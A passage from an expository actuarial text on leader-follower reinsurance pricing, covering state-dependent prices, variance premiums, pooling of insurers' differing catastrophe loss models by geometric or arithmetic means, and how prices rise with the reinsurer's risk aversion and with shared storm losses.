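With a single loading, the leader charges the same markup on a moderate loss as on a ruinous one. In Chan and Gerber's one-period game, the leader instead announces a separate price P for each state of the world. These prices must be positive and average 1. The follower starts with a random fortune X, which is low in states where it suffers large losses. After seeing the prices, it chooses a payment R for each state, positive or negative, and pays the premium E[PR]. Because prices average 1, a payment that is the same in every state costs its face value, so only the differences in R between states matter.

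The follower chooses R to maximise the expected utility of X − E[PR] + R. At the best choice, its marginal utility in each state, divided by its average marginal utility, equals the price P of that state. Write a for the follower's risk aversion, as Chan and Gerber do (it is γ elsewhere). Marginal utility is then the exponential of −a times wealth, and taking logarithms gives the demand

R = −X − (1/a) ln P + k,

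where k is any constant. If P is 1 in every state, the follower insures completely. It buys less protection for states with higher prices.

A leader that does not mind risk maximises its expected gain E[PR] − E[R], which equals E[(P − 1)R]. Substituting the demand, differentiating with respect to the price in one state and requiring prices to average 1 gives the equation that fixes P:

1/P − ln P = aX + C.

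C is the constant that makes the average price 1. The left side falls as P rises, so the price is highest in the states where the follower is poorest.

For example, suppose the follower loses 0, 2 or 4 with equal probability and has a = 0.5. The equation gives prices of 0.59, 0.89 and 1.52, respectively. The follower buys payments of 0, 1.16 and 2.09 for a premium of 1.41. The expected payment is 1.09, so the leader gains 0.32. If the leader could set only one loading and the follower could buy only non-negative payments, the best loading for the leader would be 51 per cent. The follower would then insure only the part of a loss above 2.65, and the leader would gain 0.23. Pricing each state separately raises the leader's gain by about 40 per cent.

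Boonen, Li and Quan (2025), in *Monopoly Pricing of Weather Index Insurance*, find a similar pattern. An insurer sells a farmer insurance that pays out according to weather measurements, and the farmer minimises a risk measure that puts extra weight on the worst outcomes. Using soybean yields from Iowa, they find that the insurer's profit rises when it moves from a single loading to a pricing rule with two parameters, and rises again when it moves to a fully flexible rule.

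When the leader also has exponential utility, with risk aversion m, Chan and Gerber's equation becomes

V/P − ln P = aX + C,

where V is the leader's own marginal utility in that state divided by its average. If the leader is poor in a state, V is above 1 and it sets a higher price there. As m falls to zero, V goes to 1 in every state and the earlier equation returns. The leader's wealth in each state depends on the prices, so the equation has no explicit solution, and Chan and Gerber approximate it for small risk aversions.

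Let q = m/a be the ratio of the two risk aversions and Y the leader's own random fortune before the deal. To first order, the payment is

R ≈ −(X − E[X])/(2 + q) + q(Y − E[Y])/(2 + q) + k.

The follower passes on a share 1/(2 + q) of its risk, which is one half if the leader is risk-neutral and one third if the two are equally risk-averse. The second term means that the follower also takes on part of the leader's risk, because the leader pays less when its own fortune is low. Excess-of-loss and proportional treaties lack this feature. Chan and Gerber obtain the same first-order result for a follower with quadratic utility and conjecture that, at small risk aversions, the solution does not depend on the form of the utility functions.

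### Brownian losses and the variance premium

Chen and Shen's model leads to the same division of risk in continuous time. The follower's total claims follow a Brownian motion with mean β and variance σ² per unit of time. The leader sets a price p for taking over all of the risk, and the follower keeps a share α and pays (1 − α)p. Without interest, the follower's cost per unit of time is

(1 − α)p + αβ + (γ/2)σ²α²,

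which is lowest at α = (p − β)/(γσ²). The leader's profit rate is (1 − α)(p − β) − (m/2)σ²(1 − α)². Putting in the follower's response and maximising gives

α* = (γ + m)/(2γ + m) and p* = β + γσ²α*.

The share passed on, γ/(2γ + m), equals Chan and Gerber's 1/(2 + q). This makes sense because a Brownian motion is the limit of many very small risks, and only the mean and variance matter for small risks.

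For the same reason, the Brownian model understates the price when claims are large. Insurer 1's claims have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 per unit of time. With γ = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the Brownian model gives a loading of 55 per cent and a profit of 0.45. Under the original claims process, the best loading for proportional cover is 121 per cent and the profit is 0.81.

Chen and Shen point out that the equilibrium premium has a familiar form. Since γα* = (γ + m)(1 − α*), the follower pays

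(1 − α*)β + (γ + m)(1 − α*)²σ².

The leader's premium is the expected covered loss plus (γ + m) times its variance, which actuaries call a variance premium. Chen and Shen take this as theoretical support for the variance premium when cover is proportional.

This support for the variance formula is weaker than it looks, because the leader quotes a price per unit of risk and the formula matches the premium only at the share the follower buys in equilibrium. If the leader instead announced the variance formula as its price list, with the coefficient γ + m = 0.6, a larger purchase would cost disproportionately more and the follower would keep 71 per cent of the risk instead of 55. Even with the best coefficient, 0.35, the leader would earn 0.21 per unit of time, less than half of the 0.45 it earns with a constant price per unit.

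Chen and Shen restrict the price to a range between the premium the follower collects from its own customers and an exogenous ceiling. In their numerical example, expected claims are 10 and the price must lie between 13.5 and 14.5. With both risk aversions at 0.5, the price at the start is about 14.05 and the follower keeps two thirds of the risk. A follower with a risk aversion below about 0.3 buys nothing even at the lowest permitted price, so the leader's choice of price makes no difference. A more risk-averse follower cedes more and, between the two bounds, pays a higher price. A more risk-averse leader also charges more, but the follower then cedes less.

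When the follower has exponential utility, its demand responds gradually to price, so the leader can adjust the price in small steps. This need not hold for other preferences. *Risk sharing in equity-linked insurance products* (Havrylenko, Hinken and Zagst, 2022) studies a life insurer that buys protection for a guaranteed investment product. Both sides have power utility, under which a party's willingness to bear risk grows with its wealth. The leader's best price is the highest one at which the follower may still buy the maximum amount of cover. At that price the follower is indifferent between all amounts, including none, so the leader cannot count on a sale. Havrylenko and colleagues therefore advise the leader to charge somewhat less than this equilibrium price, and propose three ways of choosing the discount.

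## Pricing when followers hold different loss models

A leader with a single follower can adopt that follower's loss model and set the price directly. With several followers, this works only if they agree about the losses. If they disagree, the leader must decide what it expects to pay out before setting prices.

### Different risks, different risk aversion, different beliefs

Followers can face different risks, as when one insurer covers beach houses in Florida and another covers cars in Bavaria. Suppose everyone agrees that insurer 2's claims are more frequent and larger than insurer 1's, with the claim rates and mean sizes from the earlier examples. If both insurers have a risk aversion of 0.5, a risk-neutral leader charges each the markup derived for a single follower, which is 2.00 for insurer 1 and 2.67 for insurer 2.

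Followers can also differ in risk aversion. If both insurers have claims of mean size 1 but insurer 2's γ is 0.4, the leader charges insurer 2 a factor of 1.67 instead of 2.00. In both cases the leader knows the expected cost of each contract, so it only has to solve the one-follower problem twice.

Now suppose that the same storms hit both insurers and cost each the same amount, but the insurers hold different beliefs about them. In Example 5.7 of Kroell and colleagues, insurer 1 assumes a claim rate of 2 and a mean claim size of 1, while insurer 2 assumes a rate of 2.5 and a mean size of 1.25. Covering the part of each claim above 1 costs an average of 0.74 per unit of time if insurer 1 is right and 1.40 if insurer 2 is right. The leader therefore has two estimates of the cost of the same cover, at most one of which is correct.

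Such disagreement is common because insurers estimate their losses with computer models that they build themselves or license from different vendors. In *Quantile-based risk sharing with heterogeneous beliefs*, Embrechts, Liu and colleagues give these internal models as their reason for studying firms that disagree. The leading commercial models' estimates of the insured loss from a one-in-250-year Florida hurricane have ranged from $54 billion to $151 billion.

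Kroell and colleagues distinguish risks from beliefs by labeling each model of an insurer's own losses with both the insurer that suffers the losses and the insurer that holds the belief. With two insurers, there are four such models, plus two models of the shared losses.

Kroell and colleagues require the leader to price every contract on a single model, to avoid two problems with pricing each contract on the buyer's own model. In the storm example, the leader would assume two storms a year for insurer 1's contract and two and a half for insurer 2's, although the storms are the same. It would also ignore whatever insurer 2 knows about storms when it priced insurer 1's cover.

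### Combining the models into one

A loss model can be written as a single function v(z), the number of claims of size z per unit of time. It equals the claim rate multiplied by the density of claim sizes, so for exponentially distributed claims v(z) = (λ/ξ) exp(−z/ξ).

The leader looks for one such function q(z) that lies as close as possible to all the followers' functions. Kroell and colleagues measure distance by relative entropy, which is the average of the logarithm of q's probability divided by v's, taken over outcomes that q generates. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. For claims processes it has one part for the rates and another for the sizes, and per unit of time the two add up to

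∫ [ q ln(q/v) − q + v ] dz.

The leader gives follower k's model a weight π_k, with the weights adding up to 1, and minimises the weighted sum of these distances. The weighted sum of the terms ln v_k is the logarithm of the weighted geometric mean g = v₁^π₁ · v₂^π₂ · …, so the whole sum becomes

∫ [ q ln(q/g) − q + a ] dz,

where a is the weighted arithmetic mean π₁v₁ + π₂v₂ + …. The leader's choice of q does not affect a. At each claim size the leader therefore has to minimise q ln(q/g) − q, whose derivative is ln(q/g). This is negative when q is below g and positive when q is above it, so the best choice is q = g at every claim size.

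This is the barycentre model, which the leader in Kroell and colleagues' paper uses for pricing when it maximises expected wealth and makes no further allowance for the models being wrong. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (Vecer, 2026) gives the general identity behind the calculation. For any candidate model, the weighted relative entropy to the experts' models equals the relative entropy to their normalised geometric mean plus a constant.

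The barycentre exists only if the distances are finite. Jaimungal and Pesenti (2024), in *Kullback-Leibler Barycentre of Stochastic Processes*, combine models in which a quantity follows a continuous random path, and they let the experts disagree only about its drift. If the experts disagree about its volatility, the relative entropy between their models is infinite, because even a short stretch of a continuous path reveals the volatility exactly. Insurer 1's losses have a variance of 4 per unit of time and insurer 2's have a variance of 7.81, so approximating the claims by Brownian motions would leave the leader with no barycentre to price on. A claims process avoids the problem because a finite record of claims never reveals the claim rate exactly.

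For exponentially distributed claims the geometric mean is again exponential, with pooled mean Ξ and pooled rate Λ given by

1/Ξ = π₁/ξ₁ + π₂/ξ₂ and Λ = Ξ · (λ₁/ξ₁)^π₁ · (λ₂/ξ₂)^π₂.

In the storm example, λ/ξ happens to be 2 for both insurers. With equal weights, 1/Ξ = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the pooled mean is 1.11 and the pooled rate is 2/0.9 = 2.22.

### Two insurers with the same storms

At a limit of α, insurer k pays exp(γα) times the expected covered loss under its own model, which is λ_k ξ_k exp(−α/ξ_k). The leader expects to pay out ΛΞ exp(−α/Ξ). Its expected profit from insurer k per unit of time is therefore

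λ_k ξ_k exp[(γ − 1/ξ_k)α] − ΛΞ exp(−α/Ξ).

A risk-neutral leader adds up the profits from its contracts, so it can choose each limit separately, even though the same storms trigger both contracts. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

exp[(γ − 1/ξ_k + 1/Ξ)α_k] = (Λ/λ_k)/(1 − γξ_k).

For insurer 1, the coefficient of α is 0.5 − 1 + 0.9 = 0.4 and the right side is (2.22/2)/0.5 = 2.22, so the limit is ln(2.22)/0.4 = 2.00 and the price factor is exp(0.5 × 2.00) = 2.71. For insurer 2, the coefficient is 0.6 and the right side is 2.37, which gives a limit of 1.44 and a price factor of 2.05.

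| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price factor 1 + η*, own model | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Price factor 1 + η*, pooled model | 2.71 | 2.05 |
| Retention limit, own model | 1.39 | 1.96 |
| Retention limit, pooled model | 2.00 | 1.44 |
| Premium, own model | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Premium, pooled model | 0.74 | 2.03 |
| Follower's total cost, own model | 3.00 | 5.44 |
| Follower's total cost, pooled model | 3.26 | 4.95 |

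Pooling raises the price factor for the optimist, insurer 1, and lowers it for the pessimist, insurer 2. The reason is easiest to see if we write the condition as a product:

1 + η_k = [1/(1 − γξ_k)] × [claims above α_k that the leader expects] / [claims above α_k that follower k expects].

The first factor is the old markup, which depends only on how the follower assesses its losses. The ratio adjusts for the leader's different assessment. The leader expects 1.36 times as many claims above 2.00 as insurer 1 does, so a unit of cover, as insurer 1 counts units, costs the leader 1.36, and the product is 2.00 × 1.36 = 2.71. The leader expects only 0.77 times as many claims above 1.44 as insurer 2 does, so the product for insurer 2 is 2.67 × 0.77 = 2.05. By its own estimate, insurer 1 pays a high price for cover it will rarely use, so it buys less, while insurer 2 considers its cover cheap and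 buys more.

Insurer 2, the pessimist, still pays more for the same contract. At the pooled prices, cover for the part of each claim above 1.5 would cost insurer 1 1.21 and insurer 2 1.93, because the leader applies each loading to the buyer's own expected loss. On separate models, the premiums would be 0.89 and 2.51. Pooling therefore reduces the ratio of the two premiums from 2.8 to 1.6, but the leader still needs some way to stop insurer 1 from buying cover on insurer 2's behalf.

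The leader's own gain from changing its prices is modest. Under the pooled model it expects a total profit of 1.68 per unit of time at the new prices, compared with 1.60 if it kept the prices of 2.00 and 2.67. The choice of weights has a larger effect on what the followers pay:

| Weight on insurer 2's model | Pooled rate | Pooled mean | Insurer 1's price factor | Insurer 2's price factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
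| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 0.25 | 2.11 | 1.05 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 1.11 | 2.71 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 2.35 | 1.18 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 4.61 | 2.67 |

Insurer 1's price is much more sensitive, because its disagreement with the leader grows with claim size. With equal weights, the leader expects 1.36 times as many claims above 2 as insurer 1 does, and three times as many above 10. When the leader raises its price, insurer 1 raises its limit and buys cover only for larger claims. The two disagree even more about these claims, which justifies a still higher price. The opposite happens with insurer 2. As its limit rises, the leader's estimate of the cost of the remaining cover falls relative to insurer 2's, which holds the price down.

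The leader and the optimist do not trade at all if they disagree enough. If the leader believed that claims had a mean size of 2 or more and arrived at least as often as insurer 1 believes, the most insurer 1 would pay for cover at any limit would be less than the leader's expected payout.

### What the arithmetic mean would change

Vecer shows that whether the closest model is the geometric mean depends on the order in which relative entropy compares the models. Kroell and colleagues average over outcomes that the candidate model generates. If the leader instead averaged over outcomes that each follower's model generates, the closest model would be the arithmetic mean. Both orders measure closeness, and neither is mathematically preferable.

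The geometric and arithmetic means differ most when one party is nearly certain. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) considers one expert who gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another who gives it 0.5. The equally weighted geometric pool is about 0.03, while the arithmetic mean is 0.25. This difference would matter greatly to a reinsurer if the event were a hurricane that destroys a city.

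If one follower considers claims above some size impossible, its function is zero for those claims, so the geometric mean is zero there too, whatever the other followers think. Kroell and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no insurer rules out what another considers possible. A very thin tail in one model has a similar but milder effect.

The geometric mean also never exceeds the arithmetic mean at any claim size, so a leader that uses it never expects to pay out more than the average of the followers' estimates. The difference is small in the storm example, where the leader's expected loss is 2.47 per unit of time and the followers' average is 2.56, but it grows quickly with disagreement. If both insurers expect two claims per unit of time, but one expects a mean claim size of 1 and the other a mean of 4, the pooled model has a claim rate of 1.6 and a mean size of 1.6. The leader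 then prices as if fewer claims arrived than both insurers expect. Its expected loss is 2.56, while the average of the insurers' estimates is 5.

Kroell and colleagues describe the weight π_k as the leader's prior belief in insurer k's model. If this means the probability that insurer k's model is the true one, the leader should combine the models with the arithmetic mean rather than the barycentre, because the expected cost of a contract is then the probability-weighted average of its cost under each model. A risk-neutral leader using this mean would charge insurer 1 a factor of 2.92 instead of 2.71, and insurer 2 a factor of 2.12 instead of 2.05. This leader expects about 70 per cent more claims above 10 than under the barycentre model, so large claims matter more to it.

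Practitioners mostly prefer the arithmetic mean. Calder, Couper and Lo (2013), in *Catastrophe Model Blending*, compare four ways of making a "50-50" blend of two catastrophe models. An insurer can average the probabilities of a given loss or the losses at a given probability, using either mean. They warn that the results can differ greatly, and recommend averaging probabilities when adding up catastrophe exposures. They justify this by the same rule of probability and note that it matches the usual practice of averaging the models' expected losses when pricing a contract.

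One advantage of the geometric mean is that the leader can pool the models before or after updating on new evidence and get the same result, provided everyone multiplies each v_k by the same factor at each claim size. This works because the weights add up to 1, so the factor can be taken outside the geometric mean. With the arithmetic mean, the leader also has to shift the weights towards the models that predicted the evidence better. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) points out that an arithmetic mixture often has several peaks, because each model keeps its influence. The geometric mean of exponential models is exponential, and that of Gamma models is Gamma, which is why the price in the storm example has a formula.

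The barycentre is best understood as a compromise between models that are all somewhat wrong. It is a poor guide for a leader who thinks one of the models is right but does not know which. A leader worried about catastrophes has more reason to hold this second view, because it would lose most by underestimating the tail. Kroell and colleagues' full model partly addresses this worry by adding a penalty that makes the leader give more weight to larger losses.

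### Own and shared losses together

In Example 5.3, Kroell and colleagues give each insurer its own losses in addition to the shared ones and switch to proportional cover. Claim sizes follow Gamma distributions. In insurer 1's model, each insurer has shared losses at rate 2 with shape 1.5 and scale 1, and own losses at rate 1.67 with shape 1.25 and scale 1. In insurer 2's model, the shared losses have rate 2.5, shape 2 and scale 1.25, and the own losses have rate 2, shape 1.5 and scale 1. Each insurer's expected loss per unit of time is 5.09 under insurer 1's model and 9.25 under insurer 2's. Under both models, a large shared loss for one insurer tends to come with a large shared loss for the other. Both insurers have a risk aversion of 0.5, so they again differ only in their loss models.

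As the leader moves its weight from insurer 1's model to insurer 2's, it raises both loadings. Insurer 1 cuts the share of its losses that it reinsures from 34 to 22 per cent, and insurer 2 cuts its share from 29 to 25 per cent. By the follower's first-order condition, these shares imply loadings that rise from roughly 160 to 230 per cent for insurer 1 and from roughly 390 to 460 per cent for insurer 2. At any weight in between, insurer 1 pays a higher loading than it would if the leader used only insurer 1's model, and insurer 2 pays a lower loading than it would if the leader used only insurer 2's, as in the storm example.

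Insurer 1 again responds more. As the weight shifts, the leader's cost of a unit of cover rises from 1 to 1.82 relative to insurer 1's expected losses, but only from 0.55 to 1 relative to insurer 2's. Insurer 2's loading is also so high that the leader's cost is a small part of the price.

The optimist had the higher loading in the storm example, but here the pessimist's is higher at both ends of the range. The general result is only that when the leader expects more losses than a follower does, that follower pays more than it would if priced on its own model. Which of two followers pays the higher loading also depends on the form of cover and on how much each fears large claims.

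In the example, the pooling rule also treats insurer 1's own losses oddly. To price them, the leader averages both insurers' beliefs about them and gives insurer 2's beliefs the same weight as it does for shared storms. Insurer 2 may know a good deal about storms in the region but probably knows little about insurer 1's customers. A leader could easily set separate weights for each stream of losses, giving insurer 1's model most of the weight on insurer 1's own claims.

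### Should a leader trust its customers' models?

One argument for the leader using the followers' models to estimate its own costs is that an insurer knows its policyholders, their buildings and its own way of settling claims better than any outsider does. This also requires no further information, since the leader in this game already knows every follower's model.

Customers, however, have a reason to misreport their loss models. If insurer 2 presented insurer 1's model as its own, the leader would think the two agreed and charge both a factor of 2.00. If insurer 2 then bought the same contract as insurer 1, it would pay a premium of 1.00 instead of 2.03, and its total cost, calculated with its true model, would fall from 4.95 to 3.84. The assumption of common knowledge rules this out, but a real reinsurer cannot rely on that assumption.

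A reinsurer also sees claims from many insurers in many countries, and it can run a client's portfolio through models of its own choosing. Slides from a Casualty Actuarial Society (2014) seminar describe a spectrum from insurers that use one catastrophe model for everything to companies that blend several models for each account, and name reinsurers as the main group to have reached that last stage. In earlier work on reinsurance games that Andraos and colleagues review, every participant, including each seller, holds its own beliefs.

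The pricing result does not depend on where the leader's model comes from. The formula for α_k uses only the leader's rate Λ and mean Ξ, which could also come from the reinsurer's own scientists. The leader could also add its own model to the pool and give it a weight. As long as the leader expects more large claims than the optimist and fewer than the pessimist, the optimist pays more than it would on its own model and the pessimist pays less. The barycentre of the customers' models is one way to get such a model. With an outside model, the leader might also expect more losses than any of its customers, and then all of them would pay more.

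Calder and colleagues stress that models must be good before they are pooled, and advise using a single model where it is clearly superior. The reinsurer Gen Re warns in *When Two Cat Models Diverge and Neither Is Right* that an underwriter who averages two models, or relies mechanically on one, can charge too little to cover losses over time. It advises underwriters to find out why the models differ. For example, one may capture wind speeds at landfall better, while another is more accurate about the effect of deductibles.

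### Where the weights come from

Kroell and colleagues take the weights as given, and so do Jaimungal and Pesenti, who suggest that they could be the probabilities, in the light of the data, that the data come from each expert's model. In the storm example this calculation is simple. After t years with total claims of S per insurer, the logarithm of the odds in favour of insurer 1's model, starting from even odds, is

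0.5t − 0.2S.

If insurer 1 is right and total claims over ten years are exactly the 20 it expects, the log odds are 1 and the leader gives insurer 1's model a weight of 73 per cent. At this pace, it takes 30 years to reach odds of 20 to 1, by which time the climate and the insured buildings would have changed. It takes even longer for rarer events. For most of a reinsurer's planning horizon, the weights therefore depend mainly on its initial judgement. Each weight is also the probability that a model is true, which is another reason to use the arithmetic mean.

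*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) describes a rule that needs no data, which the leader can use when it has no basis for judging the followers' reliability. The leader picks the weights that bring the geometric pool as close as possible to all the models at once. In the storm example, this gives insurer 2's model a weight of 58 per cent and leads to price factors of 2.90 and 2.13. These are almost the same as those from the arithmetic mean, because the rule measures closeness in the order of comparison that leads to the arithmetic mean.

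Another candidate comes from the economist Christian Gollier's work on groups whose members disagree about probabilities and share their risks efficiently. Such a group behaves as if its pessimism were the average of its members' pessimism, weighted by each member's risk tolerance, the reciprocal of risk aversion. Under exponential utility, the collective belief is exactly a geometric mean. If insurer 1 had a risk aversion of 0.5 and insurer 2 had one of 1, their tolerances would be 2 and 1, and the weights two thirds and one third. This gives the geometric mean an economic foundation, but for a different institution, such as a mutual in which insurers cover one another. A risk-neutral leader has unlimited risk tolerance, so if it joined such a group, its own belief would receive all the weight, and it would still need a way to choose that belief.

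Equal weights across followers depend on how many followers happen to use each model. If a third insurer joins the market and licenses the same catastrophe model as insurer 2, equal weights put two thirds of the total on that model, and insurer 1's price factor rises from 2.71 to 3.13, although nobody has learned anything new about storms. Calder and colleagues find blending most useful when the models rest on independent data and science, and they ask companies to support their weights with independent evidence, but their talk leaves open how to set the weights. A leader that pools its customers' models should at least count vendors instead of customers.

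## How the price rises with the leader's risk aversion

With one follower and exponentially distributed claims, the leader's risk aversion m affects the price only through the factor 1/(1 − mξ). The table shows the effect of m when the follower has γ = 0.5 and the leader accepts the follower's loss model.

| Leader's risk aversion m | Price factor 1 + η*, mean claim 1 | Retention limit, mean claim 1 | Price factor 1 + η*, mean claim 1.25 | Retention limit, mean claim 1.25 |
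|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 2.67 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 2.22 | 1.60 | 3.05 | 2.23 |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 1.83 | 3.56 | 2.54 |

The percentage rise in price depends on the size of claims, not on the follower's risk aversion. Raising m from 0 to 0.2 increases the price factor by 25 per cent when the mean claim is 1 and by 33 per cent when it is 1.25. The 25 per cent rise reduces insurer 1's expected cover from 0.50 to 0.32 per unit of time and the premium it pays from 1.00 to 0.80. The risk-averse leader therefore accepts less premium income than a risk-neutral one in order to carry fewer losses.

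The effect is much weaker when losses consist of many small claims. In the Brownian model with proportional cover, insurer 1's loading is 50 per cent at m = 0, 55 per cent at m = 0.1 and 58 per cent at m = 0.2, and it stays below 100 per cent however risk-averse the leader is. Chan and Gerber find a similar ceiling when risk aversion is small. The price they derive for each state rises with the follower's loss in that state at a rate of a(1 + q)/(2 + q), where a is again the follower's risk aversion and q is the leader's risk aversion divided by the follower's. The rate is a/2 for a risk-neutral leader and never exceeds a. With exponentially distributed claims, by contrast, the price has no ceiling.

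### Why the price cannot fall

The closed form holds only for exponentially distributed claims, but the direction of the effect is more general. Write the leader's profit rate as its premium income minus its certainty-equivalent cost, both as functions of the retention α that its price brings about. Premium income depends on α, on the follower's risk aversion and on the follower's loss model, but not on m. The cost is

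(λ/m) E[exp(m(Z − r(Z, α))) − 1].

If α rises slightly, this cost falls at the rate

λ E[r′(Z, α) · exp(m(Z − r(Z, α)))].

This is the leader's marginal saving from a higher retention. It rises with m because the exponential gives each unit of covered loss more weight when the leader is more risk-averse. The profit rate therefore has what economists call increasing differences in α and m.

The leader's best retention cannot fall as its risk aversion m rises. Suppose that a retention of 1.6 is best for a leader with m = 0.1. That leader does at least as well with 1.6 as with 1.4, so the saving from moving up to 1.6 at least offsets any premium income lost. At m = 0.2, the change in premium income is the same and the saving is larger, so the leader strictly prefers 1.6 to 1.4. The same argument excludes every other retention below 1.6. The price cannot fall either, since the follower retains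 more only when the loading is higher.

The University of Wisconsin's *Lecture 5* proves the general theorem in the same few lines and notes that the objective need not be concave or even differentiable. In the reinsurance game, the argument works for any distribution of claim sizes that leaves the leader's cost finite, and for proportional, excess-of-loss and capped cover. It also works if the leader and follower use different loss models, since only the leader's model enters the cost and only the follower's enters the premium.

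The proof does not use smoothness, so it also covers prices that jump. For example, suppose a follower with γ = 0.5 has claims of size 2 at rate 1 and size 6 at rate 0.04. The leader can charge a low price and cover part of every claim, or charge a high price and cover only the large ones. When the leader's risk aversion rises from m = 0.3 to m = 0.4, the best factor jumps from 2.04 to 9.09 and the limit from 1.42 to 4.41, so the follower goes from having cover on every claim to having it only on large ones.

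The theorem shows that the price does not fall as the leader becomes more risk-averse, though it may stay the same. For example, if a regulator caps the price and the leader already charges the maximum, a more risk-averse leader will also charge that maximum.

The argument extends to any number of followers whose losses are independent. By Gerber's theorem, the leader's costs of covering them add up, so its profit is a sum of terms that each depend on one follower's retention. The leader can therefore set each follower's price separately, and the number of followers has no effect on any price.

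### When one loss hits every follower

Shared losses break this separation. Suppose that a storm costs each of n identical followers the same amount Z, and that each has a retention limit of α. The leader pays n(Z − α) on a storm larger than α, and its exponential utility turns this sum into a product:

exp(m · n(Z − α)) = exp(m(Z − α)) × exp(m(Z − α)) × … (n factors).

Paying one follower now hurts more because the leader is paying all the others at the same moment. The number of followers appears only in the product nm, so the leader prices as if it had one follower and a risk aversion of nm. For exponentially distributed losses,

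1 + η* = 1/[(1 − γξ)(1 − nmξ)].

With γ = 0.5, ξ = 1 and m = 0.1, the price factor is 2.22 for one follower, 2.50 for two, 2.86 for three and 3.33 for four. The factor for two followers is the same as the factor in the first table for one follower and m = 0.2. With ten followers, nmξ is 1 and the leader will not sell uncapped cover at any price.

Chan and Gerber have a version of this effect with only one follower, because the leader's own wealth enters the price of each state. If the two sides are equally risk-averse, a unit of loss that the leader suffers elsewhere in a given state raises the price of that state by a/3, half as much as a unit of loss suffered by the follower. Payouts on cover already sold to other insurers against the same storm are one such loss.

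With only two followers, the leader gains little from accounting for the link between their losses. If claims arrive at rate 2, it earns 0.40 per follower at 2.50, the price that accounts for the link, and would earn 0.39 at 2.22, the price it would charge if the losses were independent. The storm itself has a larger effect, lowering the leader's profit from 0.45 per follower to about 0.40 at either price.

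How much the price rises depends on how closely the followers' losses move together:

| Two followers, m = 0.1, mean claim 1 | Price factor |
|---|---|
| Independent losses | 2.22 |
| Losses at the same moment, with independent sizes | 2.27 |
| Half of each follower's losses shared and of equal size | 2.36 |
| All losses shared and of equal size | 2.50 |

Losses that arrive together but differ randomly in size add little to the price, since a large claim from one follower usually comes with a small claim from the other. A leader that wants to price shared losses therefore needs a model of their joint sizes. Kroell and colleagues acknowledge that this model may add to the leader's model risk, but they still favour setting all prices together, because a leader that prices each contract separately ignores that it has sold cover on the same loss to several customers.

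The formula for n identical followers gives a local maximum only when nm is below γ. Raising or lowering all the limits together always reduces the leader's profit, but when nm exceeds γ, the leader can increase its profit by raising one follower's limit while lowering another's.

With two followers, m = 0.3, γ = 0.5 and ξ = 1, the formula gives both followers a price factor of 5.00 and a limit of 3.22. If the leader instead charges one of them 3.43 and the other 8.80, the limits become 2.47 and 4.35, and its total profit at a claim rate of 2 rises from 0.400 to 0.405. Because the limits differ, the leader pays both followers at once only in storms above 4.35. So a sufficiently risk-averse leader would charge different prices to two identical followers.

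### Why the proof does not extend to unlike followers

When followers differ, the leader chooses several retentions at once, and the argument needs a further condition. The operations researcher Donald Topkis proved that all the best choices rise with a parameter if each choice has increasing differences with the parameter and every two choices have increasing differences with each other. The second property, called supermodularity, means that raising one choice makes it more attractive to raise the others.

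The leader's problem meets the first condition, because a higher m increases the marginal saving from raising each follower's retention. It fails the second, because the two retentions are substitutes. If the leader raises insurer 1's retention, it pays less in a shared storm, so paying insurer 2 reduces the leader's utility by less and the leader has less reason to raise insurer 2's retention. A higher m therefore raises both retentions directly, but each increase also lowers the other.

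The University of Wisconsin's *Lecture 6* describes the same difficulty for a firm that uses labour and capital as substitutes. If wages rise, the theorem shows that the firm uses less labour and more capital, provided we treat it as choosing labour and the negative of capital. This change of variable doesn't help if the price of the firm's product rises, because the higher price encourages the firm to use more of both inputs, while using more of one reduces the benefit of using more of the other. The leader's risk aversion acts like the product price. The problem does not arise with identical followers and a common price, since there is only one retention to choose.

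Prices may still rise in any given case. The next table uses the storm example, with equal weights in the barycentre model, to compare the prices the leader sets when it ignores the link between the contracts with those it sets when it accounts for the link.

| Leader's risk aversion m | Insurer 1, link ignored | Insurer 1, link included | Insurer 2, link ignored | Insurer 2, link included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
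| 0 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 0.1 | 3.14 | 4.32 | 2.26 | 2.37 |
| 0.2 | 3.71 | 12.17 | 2.53 | 2.63 |

Both prices rise with m, but the link affects the optimist, insurer 1, far more. Insurer 1 has the higher limit even at m = 0, so the leader pays insurer 1 only in storms where it also pays insurer 2 a good deal. At m = 0.2 the limits are 5.00 and 1.93, so whenever the leader pays insurer 1, it also pays insurer 2 at least 3.06. Each unit paid to insurer 1 therefore counts at least 1.85 times as much. This leads the leader to raise insurer 1's price, and the widening disagreement over large storms raises it further. Insurer 1 ends up with almost no cover, although the leader's risk aversion is less than half of insurer 1's.

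Kroell and colleagues report that the loadings rise with the leader's risk aversion in cases where a solution exists, such as when covered losses are bounded. They derive the equations that link the prices for a leader with exponential utility, but state this result in their introduction and conclusion without a separate proof. The result needs some further condition, because it can fail when followers differ from one another.

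For example, suppose the earlier follower, with claims of size 2 at rate 1 and size 6 at rate 0.04, has its claims of size 2 because of a shared loss. That loss also costs a second follower 2, and the second follower has no other losses. Both followers have γ = 0.5, and everyone agrees on the loss model. At m = 0.2 the leader charges the first follower a factor of 2.06 and the second 1.94. At m = 0.3 the leader is better off covering only the first follower's large claims, at a factor of 8.88. It then pays the first follower nothing when the shared loss occurs, which makes covering the second follower less risky, so the second follower's price falls to 1.91.

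The fall is small, and producing it required a loss distribution with two widely separated claim sizes. For smooth distributions and followers who are not too different, a leader can reasonably expect all its prices to rise with m, but it should still check this numerically, especially if one client has rare losses much larger than the others'.

### Why a seller of ordinary goods may cut its price

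A risk-averse monopolist sometimes charges less than a risk-neutral one. *A note on pricing with risk aversion* (Colombo and Labrecciosa, 2012) shows this for a seller that cannot observe what buyers are willing to pay, under mild restrictions on its utility function and on the distribution of buyers' valuations.

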